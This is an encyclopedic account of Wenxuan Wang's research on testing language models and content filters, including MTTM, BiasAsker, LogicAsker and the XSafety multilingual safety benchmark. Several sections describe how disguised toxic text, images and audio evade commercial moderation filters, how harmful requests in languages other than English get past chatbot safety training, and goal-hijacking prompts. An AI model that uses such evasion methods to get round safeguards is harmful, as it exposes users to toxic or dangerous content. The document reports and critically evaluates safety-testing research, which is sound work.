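# Wenxuan Wang: career and research on the trustworthiness of language models

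## Education, posts and collaborators

Wenxuan Wang (王文軒) is a computer scientist and assistant professor at Renmin University of China, in Beijing. Wang tests AI systems for unsafe, biased and false output, and is best known for XSafety, a set of safety questions in ten languages. Chatbots gave more unsafe answers to the questions in other languages than to those in English. Wang came to this research from software testing and machine translation, and both fields influenced the methods.

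Most of the systems in question are large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to continue it, and it is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the single steps:

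p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This formula does not favour true or harmless text over false or abusive text, so developers train the model further. Usually, the model first learns to imitate good example answers. A second model learns to score answers as human raters would, and reinforcement learning then pushes the first model towards answers with high scores. Safety alignment is training of this kind that makes a model decline harmful requests and avoid harmful answers. Researchers often test how well it has worked with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule for comparing models.

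Several researchers share Wang's name. The ACL Anthology, a catalogue of papers in computational linguistics, has separate author pages for them, and one of these, *Wenxuan Wang*, is for a researcher who works on locating objects in images. That researcher published in the same 2024 conference volume as the XSafety paper, so a name and venue are not enough to attribute a paper. Affiliation and co-authors usually show which Wang wrote it.

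### Posts

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and a PhD at The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) under Michael R. Lyu. During the PhD, Wang interned at Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, and, according to Wang's homepage, was a visiting student with Nanyun Peng at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024), is dated August 2024. Jimmy Lee chaired the thesis committee, Lyu and Irwin King were members, and Xiangyu Zhang was the external examiner.

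Wenxuan Wang was then a postdoctoral researcher in Shuai Wang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2024 and 2025. The group's alumni list gives Wenxuan Wang's current post as Renmin and also mentions a national programme for high-level young researchers. Lyu's group at CUHK also places Wenxuan Wang at Renmin in its *Current Ph.D. Students* list, which includes graduates.

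### Collaborators

Lyu's group works on software reliability. The conference profile *Jen-tse Huang* gives its full name as the Automated Reliable Intelligent Software Engineering Lab (ARISE). Students who graduated in the same year as Wang wrote theses on failures in large cloud systems, on using software logs to study faults, and on Python programs at run time. Testers in this field assume that a program has faults and search for inputs that expose them. Wang tested chatbots and the filters around them in the same way, often with two other people from the group. Pinjia He, now at CUHK's Shenzhen campus, co-authored most of the testing papers. Yuxuan Wan shares first authorship of two of them, BiasAsker and LogicAsker. According to Wang's thesis, Wan generated the test cases, and Wang did the other experiments and the writing.

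Wang's mentors in language research were Zhaopeng Tu and Wenxiang Jiao at Tencent. Tu was a principal researcher at Tencent AI Lab, working on machine translation and later on LLMs, and now leads a Tencent team that develops AI companions. Jiao had been a doctoral student in Wang's department, supervised jointly by King and Lyu, and was already interested in translation there, according to CUHK's *JIAO Wenxiang*. Tu and Jiao continued to co-author papers with Wang when Wang's subject changed, including the XSafety paper.

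Jen-tse Huang was a fellow student of Wang's under Lyu, also interned at Tencent, and finished the PhD in 2024. Huang is now a postdoc with Mark Dredze at Johns Hopkins University. Huang is interested in psychology and led a line of research, with Wang as a co-author, in which they gave LLMs personality questionnaires and tests of emotional response. One of the resulting papers was among 86 chosen for oral presentation from 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

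The two later collaborations widened the range of systems Wang tested. With Peng, he published a study of social bias in image generators. Shuai Wang works on AI and software security, and the papers from that period deal more often with deliberate attacks and defences against them.

### Machine translation

Wang's first paper as lead author came out of the Tencent internship. Translation models at the time had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. Earlier pretraining methods had mostly trained the encoder alone. The newer mBART model pretrained both by masking phrases in ordinary text and training the network to restore the original sentence. In *Understanding and Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Pretraining for Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) asked how much the pretrained decoder contributes.

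They loaded different parts of mBART into a translation model, trained it on sentence pairs and compared the results by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. With 610,000 English–German pairs, adding the pretrained decoder to the pretrained encoder raised the score from 31.7 to 35.3. With 36.8 million pairs, both versions scored 40.8. This was partly because the decoder produced more varied word order, which BLEU penalises when there is only one human translation to match. On a test set with ten human translations per sentence, the fully pretrained model beat a model without pretraining by 2.0 points, compared with 0.4 points when there was only one.

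The pretrained decoder also made the model more prone to hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unrelated to the input. Wang and colleagues tested this by making small changes to the source sentences. They counted a hallucination when the model had translated the original sentence at least passably but its output for the altered sentence had almost nothing in common with that first translation. When they inserted a single token at the start, the rate was 7.8% with the pretrained decoder and 0.5% without it. When they masked stretches of the sentence, the rates were 15.5% and 0.5%. They explain that mBART learns to restore sentences within one language but never learns to connect two, so its decoder treats any fluent sentence as plausible, whether or not it matches the source. They proposed two remedies. Continuing the pretraining on text from the domain to be translated, such as news,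 improved translation quality, and adding noise to the source sentences during training made the model more robust.

This experiment resembles Wang's later work on content filters. The researchers change an input in a way that should barely matter and check whether the output stays about the same. Software testers use the same method to find faults when they have no correct answer to compare against.

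Jiao, Tu, Wang and Huang also worked together on Tencent's system for African languages at WMT22, an annual translation competition, as IIT Gandhinagar's *zhaopeng tu* records. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the same people put the new chatbot through a translation test. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, began in December 2022, when ChatGPT was available only through its website and could not handle large batches. They therefore drew 50 sentences at random from each test set. They asked ChatGPT itself for suitable instructions, tried three on Chinese-to-English translation and kept the best. Then they compared its output with commercial products in twelve directions between German, English, Romanian and Chinese. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 they repeated part of the comparison. Some of the BLEU scores were:

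| Direction | Google Translate | ChatGPT, December 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 45.0 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| Chinese to English | 31.7 | 24.7 | 28.5 |
| Romanian to Chinese | 39.1 | 30.8 | 37.8 |
| Romanian to English | 50.1 | 45.0 | not tested |
| English to Romanian | 46.0 | 24.9 | not tested |

Fifty sentences are too few to read much into a gap of one or two points, such as the one for German to English, but Google's 21-point lead over ChatGPT on English to Romanian is large enough to take seriously. ChatGPT did far better from Romanian to English. Jiao and colleagues suspect that it wrote Romanian poorly because it had seen much less Romanian than English text. ChatGPT also trailed Google on biomedical abstracts and Reddit comments but led on transcribed speech.

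For distant language pairs, they tried a method they call pivot prompting. The prompt asks for an English translation first and then one in the target language, so that the model can use the English version when writing the second. This raised the score for Romanian to Chinese from 27.5 to 34.2 and for German to Chinese from 30.8 to 34.7. Both starting scores were lower than in December because an update to ChatGPT had apparently made its direct translations worse.

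The paper's later subtitle, *Yes With GPT-4 As The Engine*, is based on the March results, which support it for the six directions in the rerun. Those six did not include English to Romanian, the weakest direction in December. The Chinese-to-English result also depends on the measure, since GPT-4 scored three points below Google on BLEU but made the fewest errors when the researchers examined the 50 translations by hand.

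*Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?* marks Wang's move from translation to the evaluation of LLMs. It evaluates a general chatbot as a finished product, using only its answers, and finds that translation quality depends heavily on the language. XSafety tests whether safety also varies by language.

### From translation to testing

The thesis lists ten papers from the doctorate in an order that shows the change of subject. The first is the 2022 translation study. The next four, from 2023, test software already in use. Three of them, starting with MTTM, test whether toxic material can get past content moderation software, which classifies text, images or sound as toxic or acceptable. The fourth, BiasAsker, tests chatbots for social bias. The other five papers, which appeared in 2024 or were still preprints at the time of the thesis, evaluate generative models for safety across languages, cultural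 bias, bias in images, logic and factual accuracy.

The change looks less abrupt in the fuller record at CUHK. In 2022, Wang was already a co-author of AEON, Huang's method for judging the quality of automatically generated language tests, and of a paper on inputs designed to fool image classifiers. Work on ordinary software also continued. A 2023 paper on inferring the types of variables in Python programs, which Yun Peng led, won a distinguished paper award at ASE, a software engineering conference. Later work includes turning screenshots into interface code. CUHK's *Postdoctoral Fellows* also lists a 2025 paper on testing audio moderation and a 2026 paper on generating 3D software. Translation remained a topic too, with a journal article on multilingual translation models in 2025.

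### The thesis

Wang's thesis consists of six of the ten papers, grouped under three headings from an existing taxonomy of the ethical and social risks of language models. Correctness means that a model's statements are accurate and its reasoning valid. Non-toxicity means the absence of abusive, violent or otherwise inappropriate content. Wang uses fairness to mean that answers do not discriminate by race, gender, age or similar attributes. The six frameworks are FactChecker, which turns a database of facts into questions; LogicAsker, which does the same with the laws of logic; MTTM, which disguises toxic sentences and submits them to moderation software; XSafety; BiasAsker, which asks chatbots about 841 social groups; and XCulturalBench, which checks whether answers in a given language fit the culture of its speakers.

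MTTM is the only one that tests a filter rather than a language model. Wang includes it on the ground that such filters safeguard LLMs.

Four of the six generate their tests by program, and the other two, XSafety and XCulturalBench, are benchmarks. Wang's reasons for using both start from the weaknesses of existing practice. Developers had relied partly on human testers. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 for six months before its release, and Meta put LLaMa-2 through several rounds of testing over several months. Human testers are accurate, but they are expensive and can cover only so much. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but published questions can end up in the training data of the next model, which then scores well because it was trained on them, a problem called data contamination. Most benchmarks of the time also covered established tasks, such as translation or judging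 whether a review is positive, with little coverage of the newer risks of chatbots.

Generated tests address the problem of contamination, because a program can produce new questions for every run, and many more than human testers could write. The new benchmarks address the problem of coverage, since they deal with subjects that Wang considered unstudied, chiefly safety across languages and cultural bias. Each method solves only one of the two problems. XSafety and XCulturalBench are fixed sets of questions, so once they are public they are as open to contamination as any older benchmark, and a good score from a model trained after their release is weaker evidence than the poor scores Wang first recorded. Program-generated tests suit subjects where a rule or a database supplies the expected answer, such as logic and recorded facts. A person or another model still has to judge whether an answer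 to a sensitive question in Bengali or Arabic is safe.

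## Tests generated by program for filters and chatbots

A program can write thousands of test inputs in minutes, but an input is only useful if the tester knows what the software should do with it. That answer is often not readily available, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. People could label every new sentence as toxic or acceptable, but the test would then be as slow and expensive as the human testing it was meant to supplement.

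Metamorphic testing avoids the problem in much the same way as Wang's hallucination test for translation models. The tester alters an input so that the output should stay the same, or change predictably, and checks whether it does. The expected relationship between the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 37.2° to ten decimal places, but it must equal the sine of 142.8°, so a calculator that gives different values for the two has a fault. For a content filter, the relation is that a toxic sentence must still be flagged after a change that keeps its meaning. If the filter flags the original but passes the altered version, the tester has found a mistake without anyone having to label the new sentence.

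### MTTM

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied this idea to text filters. They wanted to use changes that real users make, so they began with a pilot study of 2,000 sentences drawn at random from four public collections: English hate speech from Twitter, text messages from a British forum about spam, comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive Chinese posts. Three annotators independently judged whether each sentence was toxic and whether the writer had deliberately disguised it to get past a filter. A majority judged 1,476 sentences toxic, and 121 of these deliberately disguised.

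The researchers sorted the disguises into eleven kinds. Six work on single characters, four on words and one on sentences. They turned each kind into a metamorphic relation and programmed it for English and Chinese, as examples of an alphabetic and a character-based script.

If a change makes a toxic sentence harmless, the test wrongly counts an error when the filter passes it. Wang and colleagues therefore had two annotators rate 1,100 generated sentences from 1 to 5 for toxicity and for realism, meaning how plausible it was that a real user would make such a change. The average was 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism.

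For the test itself, the program first submits the original sentences and discards any that the filter does not flag. It alters the rest and submits them again. The result is the error finding rate, the share of generated test cases on which the tested software gives a wrong result:

error finding rate = (wrong results ÷ generated test cases) × 100%

Google's Perspective filter flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive English sentences. Altering each flagged sentence once gives 1,306 test cases. With the most effective word-level change, Perspective failed to flag 83.9% of these, or about 1,096. This calculation excludes the 327 sentences that Perspective had missed in their original form.

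The lowest and highest rates for a single kind of change were as follows. They exclude one of the eleven relations, which produced no errors in any product.

| Software | Content | Originals | Flagged | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Abuse | 1,633 | 1,306 | 19.4% | 83.9% |
| Google | Pornography | 537 | 168 | 8.3% | 51.6% |
| Baidu | Abuse | 1,515 | 985 | 0% | 38.0% |
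| Baidu | Spam | 1,000 | 280 | 0% | 52.2% |
| Baidu | Pornography | 258 | 153 | 0% | 42.4% |
| Huawei | Abuse | 1,515 | 598 | 0% | 77.4% |
| Huawei | Spam | 1,000 | 288 | 0% | 82.5% |
| Huawei | Pornography | 258 | 142 | 0% | 49.3% |

The paper's headline figures of 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei are therefore the highest results, each for one kind of change and one kind of content. The detailed results give 52.2% for Baidu. Some changes barely worked. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rules that clean up unusual text before the classifier processes it, and cite a Baidu patent that describes such rules. They also suspect that Baidu's filter was weaker on spam because the company earns most of its money from advertising, though they have no direct evidence for this.

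In the first step, Huawei's filter let through more than 900 of 1,515 undisguised abusive sentences, and Baidu's let through 720 of 1,000 undisguised spam messages. Some of these may have been mislabelled or too mild to block. Even so, a filter can have a low error finding rate and still miss many harmful sentences, because the rate only covers sentences it caught before they were disguised.

Machine learning researchers had other ways to fool language software, called adversarial attacks, which query the software repeatedly to find a change to the input that makes it fail. MTTM needs one query per test case. In a comparison on a research model, two well-known attack methods took about 73 and 605 times as long as MTTM.

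The failed cases can also be used to retrain a filter. Wang and colleagues trained their own abuse detector on English tweets and found error rates between 12.0% and 81.4% on altered sentences, depending on the type of change. They then added 300 altered sentences that the detector had misclassified to its training data and trained it again. The error rates fell to between 0% and 5.9%, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. They could not try this on the commercial filters, whose internals are not public. They also tested the retrained detector only on the kinds of change that MTTM generates, so the experiment does not show how well it would handle other kinds.

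### Images, mixed media and sound

The group then extended the method to other media. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covers toxic text inside pictures. It derived 21 relations from 5,000 social media images and tested the filters that Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent offered on 1 March 2023. Each filter had an error finding rate of 100% for at least one kind of change and 2% or less for at least one other. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) divided a toxic message between picture, text and sound, so that a filter had to combine them to understand it. The rates for products available on 1 November 2022 again reached 100% but varied widely. Alibaba's video filter missed every advertisement in the test, while Baidu's missed at most 7.6%. The audio version, *Metamorphic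 Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), came later, from Renmin. It used 14 relations and found average error finding rates of 16.7% for Nextdata, 18.3% for Assembly AI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent. The samples were small, with 33 to 99 original recordings for each product and type of content.

Both 2023 papers also report a test on 150 ordinary toxic images collected from the internet, a third each of hateful pictures, pornography and advertisements. The five commercial filters detected 97.8% of them on average. Both papers give the same figure although their lists of products differ by one, so it may come from a single experiment. This kind of filter can therefore catch nearly all ordinary toxic images but miss every image altered in a particular way.

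The high rates are good evidence that someone who tries can get toxic material past a product that companies pay for. They are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see such material, because that also depends on how many people disguise what they post. In the MTTM pilot study, about 8% of the toxic sentences contained a disguise, and those sentences came from research collections rather than a random sample of traffic. The rates also depend on which changes the researchers chose to test. Dropping the least effective ones would have raised the average error finding rate even if the filters stayed the same.

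### BiasAsker

The oracle problem is harder for chatbots than for filters, because a filter returns a label, while a chatbot answers in free text and can agree, refuse, change the subject or tell a joke. *BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by asking questions where the form of the answer alone can reveal a preference between social groups.

They merged three existing datasets into a list of 841 groups, sorted under eleven attributes such as gender, religion and profession. They then used annotated social media posts to collect properties that people attribute to such groups, such as being poor or violent. The number of properties is 5,021 in the thesis and 8,110 in the May 2023 version of the paper. The program can combine any group with any property, so it also covers prejudices that do not appear in the original posts. Wan generated the test cases, as with LogicAsker.

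Many chatbots already had defences against insulting questions. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaobing, for instance, avoided a question about which of two groups was more stupid but answered when asked which was smarter. The researchers therefore wrote a positive opposite for each negative property and used it in the questions.

BiasAsker measures two kinds of bias. The first, absolute bias, occurs when a chatbot directly places one group above another. The program asks the chatbot whether group A is smarter than group B, which of the two is smart, or why A is smarter than B. It counts the answer as biased if the chatbot agrees, picks one group or offers an explanation. The absolute bias rate is the percentage of these questions that produce a biased answer.

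Relative bias means that a chatbot treats groups differently when the questions mention only one group at a time. The program asks the same questions about each group and calculates a preference rate, the share of answers that favour the group. The relative bias rate is the variance of these preference rates:

relative bias rate = average of (preference rate of a group − mean preference rate)²

In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT agreed once when asked three times, in different words, whether short people are smart, and never when asked the same about tall people. The preference rates are 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 1/6, so the relative bias rate, which is their variance, is (1/6)², or about 0.028. If ChatGPT had agreed every time for both groups, the relative bias rate would have been zero. This part of BiasAsker closely resembles metamorphic testing, since swapping one group for another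 should leave the answer unchanged.

Wan and colleagues tested eight commercial systems and two research models, BlenderBot and DialoGPT. Six of the ten could be queried automatically, and each received 18,396 questions on absolute bias and 11,760 on relative bias. For the other four, the researchers manually entered 780 questions on absolute bias and 1,020 on relative bias.

| System | Questions entered | Absolute bias rate | Relative bias rate × 100 |
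|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Automatically | 25.03% | 0.32 |
| Kuki | Automatically | 21.78% | 0.16 |
| Cleverbot | Automatically | 7.2% | 1.08 |
| BlenderBot | Automatically | 18.41% | 0.92 |
| DialoGPT | Automatically | 22.71% | 6.97 |
| Tencent-Chat | Automatically | 6.1% | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | By hand | 2.72% | 0.85 |
| Jovi (Vivo) | By hand | 32.82% | 3.84 |
| Breeno (OPPO) | By hand | 32.05% | 1.88 |
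| XiaoAi (Xiaomi) | By hand | 26.03% | 2.41 |

The two measures can rank systems differently. GPT-3 expressed absolute bias about nine times as often as ChatGPT but had a lower relative bias rate. In ChatGPT, the groups with the highest preference rates included old people and transgender people, who tended to fare worse in the other systems. Wan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid common prejudices. If so, the training largely removed explicit comparisons between groups but left some differences in how the chatbot spoke about each one.

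For Jovi, Breeno and XiaoAi, the overall absolute rate is higher than the assistant's rate on any of the seven attributes tested, which is impossible if the overall rate is an average of the seven. This affects the paper's headline claim that up to 32.83% of questions triggered bias. ChatGPT's low rate of 2.72% is also uncertain, because it amounts to about 21 answers out of 780, and a few misclassified answers could change it considerably. BiasAsker recognises biased answers by comparing them with stock phrases of agreement, choice and explanation, and it was right for 93% of 2,600 hand-checked answers.

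The questions are also leading, such as why one religion's followers are smarter than another's. Few users ask a chatbot such questions, and a system that tends to agree with its user will score badly regardless of what it has learned about the groups. BiasAsker is better suited to finding which groups and properties a chatbot treats unequally than to estimating how much bias users encounter in conversation. The results also describe products as they were by May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release.

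### FactChecker and LogicAsker

FactChecker, which Wang describes in the thesis, tests whether models get facts right. It takes facts from large public knowledge databases as triplets, such as "Warsaw – capital of – Poland". The triplets form a knowledge graph, a network whose points are people, places or things and whose lines are the relations between them. Fixed rules turn the lines into questions with expected answers. A single-hop question follows one line, and a multi-hop question follows several, such as "In which country's capital was Marie Curie born?" Multi-hop questions test whether a model can connect facts as well as recall them. Wang ran FactChecker on six models, four commercial and two from research, and found factual errors even in leading models of the time such as ChatGPT. The generated questions could also help improve a model's accuracy. FactChecker counts an answer as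 wrong when it disagrees with the database, which may itself be wrong or out of date.

*LogicAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests logical reasoning with questions whose correct answers follow from the rules used to generate them. The team started from 34 basic rules, such as the one that allows B to be inferred from "if A, then B" and "A", and added words like "all" and "some" to the simpler ones to arrive at 208 separate skills. The program builds an argument from one or more rules, then either leaves it valid or makes it invalid by reversing the conclusion, replacing it with an unrelated statement or using a known fallacy, such as inferring A from "if A, then B" and "B". It then uses templates to turn the argument into an English yes-or-no question. The first round had 5,200 questions, 25 for each skill. GPT-4o, GPT-4, ChatGPT, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral answered between 78%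 and 98% of them correctly. Most of the six did worst at recognising fallacies.

In a second round, Wan and colleagues took the ten skills on which each model had scored lowest and generated 25 new questions for each. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 71%. The abstract's failure rates of 29% to 90% come from this round alone, so they make the models look much worse than the first round does. Most models scored below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that they had learned some rules wrongly. Bad luck in the first round would not explain this, because scores would then have recovered on new questions about the same skills.

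Generated tests are most useful here, because a program can aim new questions at areas where a model seems weak. But a model can still learn the type of question. When the researchers put worked examples from LogicAsker into the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92% to 97%. They also propose using the generated questions as training data. A high score from a model trained this way would be weaker evidence of how well it reasons in general. The reported scores are for models that were current in mid-2024 and are no guide to those in use at the end of 2026.

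## Question sets on safety across languages, cultures and images

For questions of safety and culture, which no rule of logic can settle, Wang's group compiled fixed question sets.

### XSafety

Developers did most of their safety alignment in English, although people used their chatbots in many languages. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety to test whether a harmful request in another language could get past that training. XSafety covers 14 safety issues in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German.

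To limit data contamination, they avoided the popular safety datasets from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thirteen of the 14 issues come from a Chinese benchmark. Seven of these are typical subjects such as insults, crime and privacy. The other six are attacks that use instructions to steer the model, such as goal hijacking, where the user tells it to ignore a question and repeat a harmful sentence. The last comes from an English collection on everyday physical dangers. One of its questions is whether to keep warm with antifreeze or a blanket.

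The researchers removed items specific to China, such as a question about migrants and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and kept 200 items for each issue. This gives 2,800 items per language and 28,000 in all. Google Translate produced the first version, and professional translators corrected it twice, changing 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second. They also adapted sentences that would not be harmful in the same way in another culture.

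The correction matters most for languages that machines translate badly. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which introduces a benchmark written in Bengali, cites an error rate of 71% for safety prompts that a language model had translated into Bengali. Even a perfect translation leaves out local harms absent from the original, such as fraud through the Bangladeshi payment service bKash.

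The main measure is the unsafe rate, the percentage of a model's answers that are judged unsafe:

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| Chinese | 8.1% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Spanish | 8.5% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
| Arabic | 9.2% | 17.4% | not supported | 56.6% |
| Russian | 12.5% | 14.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| French | 13.7% | 15.4% | 16.8% | 9.4% |
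| German | 14.7% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| Hindi | 18.3% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 63.2% |
| Japanese | 21.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 39.8% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 21.9% | not supported | 81.6% |
| Average without English | 15.9% | 18.7% | 23.6% | 33.4% |

Every model had its lowest rate of unsafe answers in English. ChatGPT gave about 28 unsafe answers in English and about 1,050 in Bengali, out of 2,800 in each language. In one example, ChatGPT refused to play a rich heir who mocks the poor when the prompt was in English, but played the part when it was in Chinese.

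Wang and colleagues point out that the languages in which ChatGPT was least safe generally had the least text in the training data. OpenAI had not published the language shares for ChatGPT, so the researchers used those of the earlier GPT-3, whose data was 92.65% English and less than 0.01% Bengali. The match is loose, since ChatGPT was less safe in French than in Arabic, even though French made up 1.82% of that data and Arabic 0.03%.

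Poor comprehension may account for part of the gap. The questions on everyday dangers are multiple choice, so a model that misreads one and picks the wrong option is counted as unsafe. ChatGPT did worst on these questions across languages, but they cover only one of the 14 issues, so they can add at most 7.1 percentage points to an overall rate. Vicuna's 81.6% in Bengali is harder to interpret, because a model that can barely write a language can fail for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) raises this objection to tests with free-text answers in general.

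### Asking the model to think in English

If ChatGPT had learned to refuse mainly in English, it might refuse more often when it worked through a request in English first. Wang and colleagues therefore added an instruction to think in English and then answer in the user's language. The idea is close to the pivot prompting that Wang and Jiao had used for translation. They tried it on three issues (insults, crime, and ethics and morality) in four languages:

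| Language | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 13.0% | 2.7% | 78% |
| Chinese | 15.2% | 7.7% | 49% |
| French | 15.4% | 8.1% | 47% |
| Japanese | 23.7% | 20.3% | 14% |
| Average | 16.8% | 9.7% | 42% |

The average fell by 7.1 percentage points from 16.8%, which is the 42% reduction given in the paper's abstract. Japanese started with the highest rate of unsafe answers and improved least, so one in five Japanese answers was still unsafe. The paper describes the three issues as the most challenging, although elsewhere it ranks everyday dangers and goal hijacking as the hardest. It gives no overall results for the instruction on those two issues, or for Bengali. It also does not report whether the instruction made ChatGPT refuse more harmless requests, which would be a drawback for users.

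### Checks on the automatic judge

ChatGPT itself classified answers as safe or unsafe, except on the multiple-choice questions. A language model that grades another model's answers, or its own, is called an automatic judge. Because ChatGPT was better at English, the researchers first translated answers in other languages into English with Google Translate. A clumsy translation could make a safe answer look unsafe, which would inflate the measured safety gap between English and other languages.

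Human annotators agreed with the judge, ChatGPT, on 88.5% of 1,400 answers drawn from all ten languages. When GPT-4 and ChatGPT disagreed about an answer, ChatGPT was right in 76 of 100 cases, mostly because GPT-4 had called safe answers unsafe. Claude-3 and Gemini were stricter still, flagging 85.1% and 44.8% of a set of ChatGPT's answers, of which people considered only 7.7% unsafe. The choice of judge can therefore change the measured unsafe rate more than the choice of language does.

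In the most useful check, reported in the appendix, two annotators labelled 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2, covering five safety issues in eight languages. For ChatGPT, the judge was right on 94.8% of the English answers but only 85.8% of the Russian and 86.2% of the Hindi ones. With human labels, the Hindi unsafe rate falls from 13.6% to 9.3% and the French rate from 10.0% to 6.6%. Averaged over the seven languages other than English, ChatGPT's unsafe rate is 10.4% according to the judge and 8.5% according to the annotators. Its English rates are 2.0% and 2.3%, so the gap between English and the other languages narrows from 8.4 points to 6.2. For LLaMA-2, the gap is 15.2 points with either set of labels.

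The gap is therefore real in these languages, though for ChatGPT it is somewhat smaller than the judge's ratings suggested. Each language had only 250 answers per model, too few to rank the languages reliably. The annotators were proficient in English, and if they also read translations, translation errors could have misled them too. The appendix does not include Bengali or Arabic, so the most striking figure, 37.4% for ChatGPT in Bengali, has no human check.

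Wang and colleagues name two limitations. The automatic judge is not entirely accurate, which could weaken the findings, and their instruction does not solve the problem. When revising the paper, they also ran a small test on Claude-3 and Gemini, which were new at the time, and found higher rates of unsafe responses in Chinese, Hindi and Bengali than in English. They recommend that developers align models for safety directly in other languages. They also suggest that researchers test bias and copyright across languages and study how safety training in English carries over to others.

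Wang and co-authors call XSafety the first multilingual safety benchmark. Other groups published multilingual safety studies in the same month, October 2023, including work on using translation to attack GPT-4. Their timing weakens the claim to be first, but they support the finding because they reached similar results with different questions. XSafety stands out more for the range of safety issues it covers than for being first.

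### Whether the gap remains

Newer measurements suggest that the gap has largely closed in the leading commercial models but remains in some open ones. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated another early multilingual test, MultiJail, on 13 newer models. The unsafe rate averaged 24.5% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% across English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A difference this small could be due to chance. The results also show that a model can be equally safe in two languages without being very safe in either.

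GPT-5.2, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the less-resourced languages, by 0.5 points or less. Mistral Large 3 and the small Llama 3.1-8B were less safe in those languages, by 8.8 and 17.4 points respectively. Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed by no more than one point between the two language groups, but they list a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

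Their main experiment found the opposite of Wang's result. On requests about weapons, terrorism and similar threats, 14 models scored on average 10.2 points lower for harmful content in Korean than in English, on a scale from 0 to 100. The elaborate wording of the attacks explained part of this difference. When the researchers reduced the attacks to plain requests, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe in Korean than in English.

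Llama 3.1-8B also did worse outside English in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). It gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 of its answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe (9.3%). A machine assigned some of the safety labels, and no Yoruba speaker had checked the labels for the Yoruba prompts. *MPO* (2025) reports that safety varied significantly by language in three open models, including Llama 3.1-8B.

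Researchers still use XSafety itself. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model had an unsafe rate of 12% on the English questions, and a safety method called Soteria reduced it to 5%. These rates are not comparable with the zero unsafe answers in the previous study, because unsafe rates depend on the question set and the judge, so only the differences between languages within one study are informative here.

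For the newest models, much of the evidence comes from their developers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53% with its consumer app's system prompt. These figures combine results in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so a weakness in one language might not show. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card, mentions only minimal differences between the same seven languages. Neither evaluation included Bengali, the language in which Wang found the worst results.

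Such broad claims deserve some caution. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports an audit of safety datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, which found that claims of multilingual coverage often failed when checked for a single language.

Safety can also mean giving advice that does no damage. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) scored models' advice about recovering lost data on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.967 in English and 0.925 in Bengali, while DeepSeek 3.2 scored 0.866 in English and 0.730 in Bengali. Bengali answers more often left out warnings about permanent data loss. A model could refuse harmful requests equally well in both languages and still omit these warnings more often in one of them.

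### Cultural dominance

XSafety treats a difference between languages as a fault, but in Wang's other multilingual question set some answers are expected to differ. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) used this set, which the thesis calls XCulturalBench, to examine whether a chatbot's answers fit the culture of the language in which the user writes.

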